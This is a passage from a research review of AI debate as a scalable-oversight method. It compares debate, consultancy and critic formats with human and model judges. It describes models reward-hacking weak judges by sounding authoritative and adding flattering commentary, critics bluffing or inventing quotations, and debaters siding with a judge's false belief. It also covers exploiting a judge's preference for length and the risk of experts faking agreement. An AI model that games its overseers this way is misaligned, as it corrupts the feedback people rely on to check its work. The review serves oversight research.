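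The June revision added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. One of these was the gpt-oss pair, for which the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with the answer alone, so debate's win reflects the harm done by a one-sided defence. Mathematics is also an awkward test because the models sometimes reached the right final number by bad reasoning, and a critic who objected to the reasoning would then count as wrong.

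### Why the two studies disagree

The researchers dropped the format with two solutions, in which debate had done worst. They later said they did so because debaters scored only on their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. In the critic format, the second model's only job is to examine the proposer's answer.

That change alone does not explain the reversal. Half the comparisons in the first study already used a critic, and if the published totals all use the same test, debate lost five of those eight, tied two and won one. The second study also used stronger models, new tasks and different prompts. The judges' ability probably accounts for some of the difference. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, and debate never significantly improved its verdicts, even though the arguers were much stronger in the second study.

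CodeContests+ has more reliable tests than BigCodeBench, so an answer that the researchers count as wrong is more likely to actually be wrong. The new tasks are also harder, which matters because GPT-5-mini solved so many of the first study's programming tasks that a critic had few errors to find. No experiment varied test reliability and difficulty separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

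The studies also used different scoring, accuracy in the first and macro-F1 in the second, but this didn't cause the reversal. In figures the researchers released later, debate still beat consultancy in accuracy, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

### Is a critic that may agree still a debater?

The researchers released the accuracy figures in reply to a comment on their forum post. The commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic that reasons about an answer before picking its stance is part of an elaborate grading system, not an adversary. The commenter argued that scalable oversight has to be tested in the adversarial setting.

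The researchers agreed that their format is not adversarial. They chose it because letting the critic agree makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer. For future training, they proposed rewarding and penalising the two models when they disagree, giving neither a reward when they agree, and penalising both if they agree on a wrong answer. The last rule works only if someone notices that the shared answer is wrong. In real oversight that would be the weak judge, so the models could escape the penalty by agreeing on an error the judge can't detect.

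The objection limits what the second study shows. Its critics said what they had concluded, so when they agreed with the proposer, there was no debate in the usual sense. Most of their mistakes were approving wrong answers rather than inventing faults. The study is good evidence that a sincere second opinion can help a weak judge, but it doesn't test whether the judge could cope with a critic trying to win.

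The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically. The F1 score for correct answers combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers calculated the same score for incorrect answers, using rejections, and averaged the two. Suppose a share *c* of answers is correct and the judge accepts a share *g* of them at random. Its precision is then *c* and its recall is *g*, which gives

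macro-F1 = *cg*/(*c* + *g*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)/(2 − *c* − *g*).

When half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts 50% of answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50. A judge who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, although accuracy is 50% in both cases. (The commenter gave 0.18 for the second case, which is too low for macro-F1.) Macro-F1 also depends on the share of correct answers. A judge who flips a coin scores 0.50 when half the answers are correct but about 0.40 when 90% are.

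The commenter was right that a judge who accepts nearly everything, as judges tend to in consultancy, can score lower without being any less informed. But the effect is tiny at the observed rates. For the larger Qwen pair, 73.7% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 79.0% after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference that explains about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Debate's advantage also remained significant on Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses at random.

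### Letting the experts change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets both experts abandon their answers. Two different models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then reassesses its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

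The argument for this is that a weak judge can't settle a dispute between experts. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right side when the experts still disagree. Debate never lets them agree, so its accuracy is about *q*, which is close to 50% for a very weak judge. If the judge accepts any agreement the experts reach, accuracy under the collaborative protocol is roughly

P(agree on the truth) + P(still disagree) × *q*.

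When the experts nearly always agree, this protocol beats debate if they agree on the correct answer more often than the judge would have chosen it after a debate.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects). The experts were paired as GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

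On average, judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after reading two independent consultants and 62.1% after collaboration. Collaboration's 12.9-point gain over debate averaged 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

The judge also contributed little to the gain. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy therefore almost entirely reflects how often the experts' discussion led them to the correct answer. Believing the stronger expert in each pair without any discussion would have scored 64.6%, although a real supervisor might not know which expert was stronger. Accuracy can be high even when the judge provides no supervision, as in the OpenTrust protocol that Pallavi Sudhir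 and colleagues imagined.

Jiang and colleagues also avoided the most damaging case in the first study, where both experts were wrong, by keeping only questions on which exactly one expert was right. Even then, the experts often ended up agreeing on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The researchers assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest expert would leave the protocol as vulnerable as debate. An expert that pretended to be persuaded, or persuaded its partner of something false, would produce an agreed answer that the judge would be very unlikely to question.

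## Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges of debates about invented stories start near 50% confidence in each answer, because they have no prior opinion on questions such as why a Soviet agent in an obscure science-fiction story sold ammunition to two Cubans. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as neutral and unaware of which answer the model favours, and they expect that real supervisors will often fall short of this. People who check an AI system's claims about medicine or policy will usually already have an opinion on the subject.

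A mistaken opinion makes a debate harder to judge correctly, even for someone who weighs the arguments without bias. Suppose the arguments are three times as likely to arise if an answer is true as if it is false. They should raise a neutral judge's confidence in that answer from 50% to 75%. If the answer is true but a judge starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same arguments should raise that judge's confidence only to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4, and the judge will still choose the wrong answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would make judging correctly even harder.

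### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges with opposing views about COVID-19. They used 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

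Judges first gave a verdict of true or false, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a second verdict. The debaters and consultants could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, which the judges could not read. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
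|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultants. The published counts imply that mainstream judges believed 71% of the consultants who defended a wrong verdict, while sceptics believed 53%. Both groups believed more than 80% of the consultants who were right. People who distrusted official pandemic advice were perhaps also less willing to trust an AI consultant.

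Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Two features of the design limit these results. The debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers picked 51 of the 68 consultancy judges to take part, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. That gives debate an advantage, but it doesn't explain why mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancy. The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before seeing any arguments, so the experiment tests people with strong opinions more than people whose opinions had led them to wrong answers.

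Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same claims while playing each person in the study, based on that person's demographic details and beliefs. After debate, these imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judge was playing and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. The researchers think such judges are promising for supervising advanced models. But the imitations agreed with the people they were playing on only 66% of debates. Two judges with these accuracy rates but unrelated errors would agree on about 61%, so the imitations are weak evidence of how people with those beliefs judge a debate.

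### Ten discoveries and no text to quote

To make sure that many judges started out wrong, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports 507 decisions from five human experiments. It is an extended version of a paper accepted at the NeurIPS conference.

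Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, each of which fit one of the general statements. In this example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up on the idea as unworkable.

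Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech, and the participant answered again. The debaters had no hidden text or verified quotes. If one mentioned Concorde's commercial flights and the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, the judge had to decide whom to believe.

| Protocol and judge's general belief | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
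|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = .028), with 19 judges switching from a wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. Consultancy produced no gain, as 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet judges' average confidence rose by 16 points in consultancy, compared with 10 in debate.

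Debate therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, but it didn't make the judges reliable. A score of 57.6% means 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would give a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The judges improved significantly only over their own low starting point. Those with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right.

The comparison with consultancy is also less reliable than it looks. The final scores differ by nine points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, which by a rough calculation would be significant on its own (p of about 0.03). But the debate judges began ten points lower and had more errors to correct.

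Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Because the two figures come from different questions, the researchers compared the second with chance and got p = 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests. They infer that the benefit transferred mainly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% from the main debate experiment. But the interval for the difference between those figures runs from −15 to +13 points, and neither figure is clearly above 50%, so the results are compatible with either a useful transfer or none.

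These judges did far worse than the judges of earlier debates about stories, who were right 84% to 88% of the time. False beliefs are one possible reason, but the earlier judges also had verified quotes, longer speeches and much more practice. The researchers wrote the statements from published sources, and no experts in the ten fields checked them.

### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers did not interfere with their knowledge.

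| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The paper's title suggests a bigger difference between people and models than these figures support. Every model's starting score was higher than the people's final score, probably because the facts were in its training data, and the five larger models had few errors left to correct. Consultancy didn't help either. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with it (p = .041).

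The three small models lost accuracy mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time, respectively. Weak judges with this bias would undermine debate whatever the debaters said. The researchers averaged over both orders, which exposes the bias but does not remove it.

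To make the models more like misinformed people, the researchers told them in their instructions that they held a true or a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. It is doubtful whether such a judge believes anything. The researchers asked each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so the results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

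### Juries

Theorists have proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, arguing that a debater would find it harder to exploit the errors of several different judges at once.

Carro and colleagues simulated 72 human juries by grouping the existing answers of three people who had read the same debate and counting the majority's answer as the jury's. Jury accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score of any human protocol in the study. Both gains are significant (p = .028). But weighting raised the number of correct juries after the debate only from 45 to 47, and the gain from debate was 14 juries with or without it.

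Simple arithmetic shows what voting can add. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three judges each independently have probability *p* of being right, their majority is right 78% of the time when *p* = 0.7 and 41% of the time when *p* = 0.44. Voting therefore magnifies any lean the judges have after the debate. In the study, accuracy depended much more on who was on the panel than on how the researchers counted the votes. Unweighted groups in which most members held a true general belief reached 83.3% after debate, while those with a misinformed majority reached 41.7%.

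In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. When one person deliberated with two language models, the person's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

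The researchers built panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned one general belief to a narrow majority of each panel and the other to the rest. On three-judge panels, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the judges had to reach a consensus (p = .022). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong.

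On these uniform panels, minority judges gave up a true belief more often than a false one. With three judges and no need for consensus, those with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, which would count against the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference isn't significant after correction, and the models may just have held the false belief more firmly because they had been told to take a view that conflicted with their existing knowledge.

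In seven-judge panels that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while accuracy in uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different personas, so either the variety of models or the variety of personas could explain the improvement. Increasing panel size from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

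### An adviser who is usually right

A judge can also have an opinion about the adviser. Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI system was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and tested whether they could catch its mistakes. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with the model and answered again. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both options before the chat.

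After the chat, people were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted the model's answer every time (75%). Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but it made people defer less. The average shift would have taken someone who was 50% confident in the model's answer to 83% without the arguments and to about 74% with them. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar benefit from opposing arguments when the judges were models.

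Participants overcame the model's error in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

In a second study, people were no more accurate than GPT-4 even after researching its answers online. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, again close to GPT-4's 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

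Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people with an assistant outscored the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that people did well by answering what they knew and trusting the assistant with the rest. That strategy would stop helping once a model knew everything its supervisors knew. Participants may also have been wrong more often after longer exchanges because they talked longest about the questions they found hardest.

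### Siding with the judge

If debaters can guess what a judge believes, the judge's opinion gives them a reason to lie. In the human debates of Carro and colleagues, the honest side won 89% of the time when the judge started with the right answer and 35% when the judge started with the wrong one. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, the figures were 87% and 43%. When judges started with the wrong answer, these debates therefore didn't meet the condition for an honest equilibrium, and a debater would have won more often by defending the judge's mistake.

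The same incentive is a problem for open consultancy, which relies on the truth being easier to defend. When judges in Rahman and colleagues' study started with a wrong verdict, they ended up believing 81% of the consultants who agreed with them and 75% of those who correctly disagreed. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that consultants would persuade judges more often by being honest on such questions.

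*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to choose the judge's side over their own when they could pick which side to argue. The experiments used moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, so they could measure persuasiveness but not accuracy. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. Before each debate or consultancy, they described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, then let the model pick its side.

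In the debates themselves, however, models were more persuasive when they defended what they had said they believed. This would make it less effective for a model to argue against its own view to please the judge. The difference may not come from the quality of the arguments, because when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it preferred those that went against the model's own view, especially for clarity and relevance. The experiment also can't show whether the disadvantage of arguing against one's own view outweighs the advantage of agreeing with the judge, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not hold the opinions that the researchers had described to the debaters.

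## Training models to win debates

Almost all the debaters and consultants described so far were models following a prompt. A prompted model argues as its earlier training inclined it to, which for chat models usually means helpfully and fairly honestly. The hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about models trained over thousands of debates to argue in whatever way wins.

The difference between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a misleading style of argument always persuades the judge, but a model writes that way only once in 1,000 attempts. A best-of-16 sample would contain such an argument only about 1.6% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning could make it the model's normal style. Reinforcement learning can also make rare good habits common, such as finding the one passage that settles a question. Prompting models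 to argue can't show which kind of habit will dominate after training.

### How the reward works

When researchers supply two answers to each question, debate training repeats these steps:

1. The same model writes an argument for each answer.
2. A judge model reads both arguments and gives each answer a probability.
3. The argument for the answer the judge prefers earns a positive reward, and the other argument earns a negative one.
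4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes more like the winning argument and less like the losing one.

In consultancy training, the model argues for one assigned answer, the judge reads only that argument, and the reward is the judge's confidence in the answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model writes its own answer, and the reward is the judge's approval. In debate, the model can also write its own answer, which a second copy of the model then criticises before the judge decides. The copy that wrote the answer receives *r*, the judge's approval, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. None of these rewards is calculated using the correct answer.

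When researchers assign the answer a model must defend, training can change only how well the model argues, so they check whether the judge becomes more accurate. Training can also make the answers themselves better or worse if the model writes its own, and the quality of those answers is what developers ultimately care about.

### Early trials on hidden-text questions

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the opposing answer, which equals the logarithm of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the debater defending the first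 received a reward of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and its opponent received −1.39.

The debaters got better at winning. The judge's accuracy also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was training the judge on the correct answers at the same time. Both figures average over the same range of debaters, so the gain came from the judge's training. With the judge held fixed, more skilled debaters brought no clear improvement in accuracy. A comparison judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67% on new questions, so the judge trained on debates had learned how to read them rather than how to guess which answers tend to be right.

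In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts before the experiment to make it less agreeable and better calibrated. This made consultancy a stronger competitor to debate than in earlier work.

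During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches whenever it was its turn, and the debate continued separately from each. Each debater spoke twice, so every debate branched into four endings. The value of a speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer over the endings that followed from it. The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. The standard method considers only which text is better. Arnesen and colleagues also took into account how much better it was, by training the model towards the preference

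P(prefer speech 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of the speeches and *γ* is 7 for debate. If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 60%, the target is 67%. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the target is 89%. The method also keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, which limits how strange its arguments can become.

Over the final round of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only imitated transcripts. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge believed them about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. The reported p-value for the debate result is below one in a million. But four points is only about 17 of the 433 test questions, so the calculation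 presumably counts many debates about the same questions.

### What was left of debate's advantage

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The accuracy figures are averages over the different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's argument | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's argument separately, averaging the two verdicts | 72% |
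| Double consultancy | Both sides' arguments together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' arguments, with replies | 77% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Four of those points come from the judge hearing about both answers and three from comparing them side by side, which leaves two for anything specific to debating. Replies probably don't explain those two, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge's decisions.

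Training against an opponent may also have changed which habits helped a model persuade the judge. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. A consultant can still persuade the judge with so little evidence because the judge never sees a better case to compare it with.

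The consultants also seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of the debaters almost exactly matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Part of that difference may be statistical, because the consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to weaken correlations.

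The results support debate training over consultancy training, but the judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it did not have access to the story. Supervising a model more capable than the judge is harder.

### Reward and accuracy come apart

A team at Google DeepMind studied that problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Models wrote their own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge saw everything they wrote except their private reasoning. The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

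In the RLAIF runs, the judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that accepted it. In the debate runs, a critic with the same weights wrote a short critique before the judge decided. Both the proposer and the critic kept learning. If six of eight verdicts accepted the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the true answers, with a reward of one for a match and zero otherwise, to estimate how much it could learn from reliable feedback.

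| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Under RLAIF, the judge's reward kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.75. The model then learns to write more persuasively without solving any more problems, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.94, but accuracy is still 70%. Correctness also now makes less difference to the reward. The judge's acceptance rate was about 60 points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones (93% against 33%), but is now only about 15 points higher (99% against 83%). Further training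 can therefore increase the reward by making solutions more persuasive, even if fewer of them are correct.

The researchers tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *FN* is the number of correct solutions it rejects. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.29. In the experiment, it fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

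The RLAIF model learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and surround its solutions with favourable commentary unrelated to the mathematics. One form of it appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These habits are easy to learn because they work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some. Consistent with this, the model's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. The gap between the reward on practice problems and on new ones was large after training on true answers, but much smaller after training with a judge.

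Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studies the same failure in self-play with judges that have no reference answer. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy can be at most one minus the accuracy, because a judge cannot approve more than 100% of answers. A model that is right 95% of the time can get at most five percentage points of undeserved approval, but one that is right 70% of the time can get up to 30, so the gap can be larger on harder tasks.

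### What the critic changed

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, which gave it an incentive to point out skipped steps that could go unchallenged without a critic. The proposer still took shortcuts in the debate runs, but it did not develop the same tricks as the RLAIF model.

Debate's peak accuracy was only about two points higher than RLAIF's, closing 45% of the gap to training on true answers. The DeepMind researchers consider it more important that debate's accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know to stop training then.

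The two-point difference is weaker evidence for debate than the reported 99.87% probability that debate was better suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% also depends on a single run with true answers. The researchers trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Slower learning alone would delay any exploitation of the judge, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because debate reached a higher peak and its accuracy then held steady.

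The researchers tested whether the players were still learning by having each version of the proposer face slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Both sides improved at first and then roughly stabilized. The researchers found no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

The critic's prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it was rewarded only for rejections. When the prompt instead asked for the strongest case against the solution, the critic ended up arguing the same way. This is relevant to the study by Elasky and colleagues, in which critics could agree with the proposer, because a critic that sincerely agrees when prompted may stop doing so if its reward depends on disagreement.

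Training also raised accuracy when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower but reached a similar peak under both RLAIF and debate. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might not stop as readily.

Debate helped more with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. RLAIF then failed faster. Adding a critique helped, and adding a reply from the proposer helped further, raising accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary debate with the standard judge. The proposer's solutions improved even though neither side argued very honestly. Critics often bluffed or made up quotations,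 and proposers answered with accusations and heavy emphasis.

Preliminary versions of debate training that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. The researchers conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, but the evidence on this point is mixed. They cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who used best-of-N selection instead of training and found that adding a critic raised accuracy but optimising the critic contributed little.

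### Why accuracy levelled off

If the critic could always get the judge to see the truth, debate should have done about as well as training on true answers. The DeepMind researchers don't know why it did worse, but one of their experiments suggests that the main difficulty is convincing the judge, since the critic can recognise many errors that the judge won't accept as errors. They trained critics on a fixed set of solutions, using the answer key. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do this reasonably well, but one that had to bring the frozen judge to the right verdict improved only slowly.

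The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear learning signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict. The scoring rule also made judging harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. Even after the critic exposed a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to know whether to reject the answer. This removes part of the benefit Irving and colleagues expected, since the judge in their prime-counting example only has to check one small step.

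The word limit on critiques probably reduced accuracy somewhat as well. In preliminary runs without a limit, critics won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but some errors in advanced mathematics are hard to explain in 150 words. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them in some such way. The finding that debate reduces reward hacking therefore applies to debate with a length limit, which the researchers added after debate without one failed.

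### A critic that exploits the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. According to the DeepMind researchers, a model from the Qwen3 family proposed solutions to an easier set of mathematics problems, a copy of that model criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

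The experiments differed in many ways, so the contrast has several possible causes. The DeepMind researchers emphasise that their models were more capable and their problems harder. They think Wells and colleagues had to weaken their proposer by limiting the length of its reasoning, because it could already solve most of the problems. DeepMind's word limit on critiques may matter at least as much. In both experiments the critic gained from every rejection, and in DeepMind's main version it also spoke last. Without a limit on the length of its critiques, the critic came to dominate in DeepMind's experiment too.

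Easy problems also affect which mistakes a judge can make. When the proposer is nearly always right, the judge has few chances to approve a wrong answer, which is the mistake Zhou's limit concerns. The judge can still be persuaded to reject some of the many correct answers that a critic is free to attack.

It may seem odd that accuracy could rise while the judge got worse. A small calculation shows how both can happen, and how a fixed bias can reverse the winner. Let *m* be how much stronger the case for a solution looks to the judge than the case against it, and suppose the judge accepts the solution with probability

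1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)).

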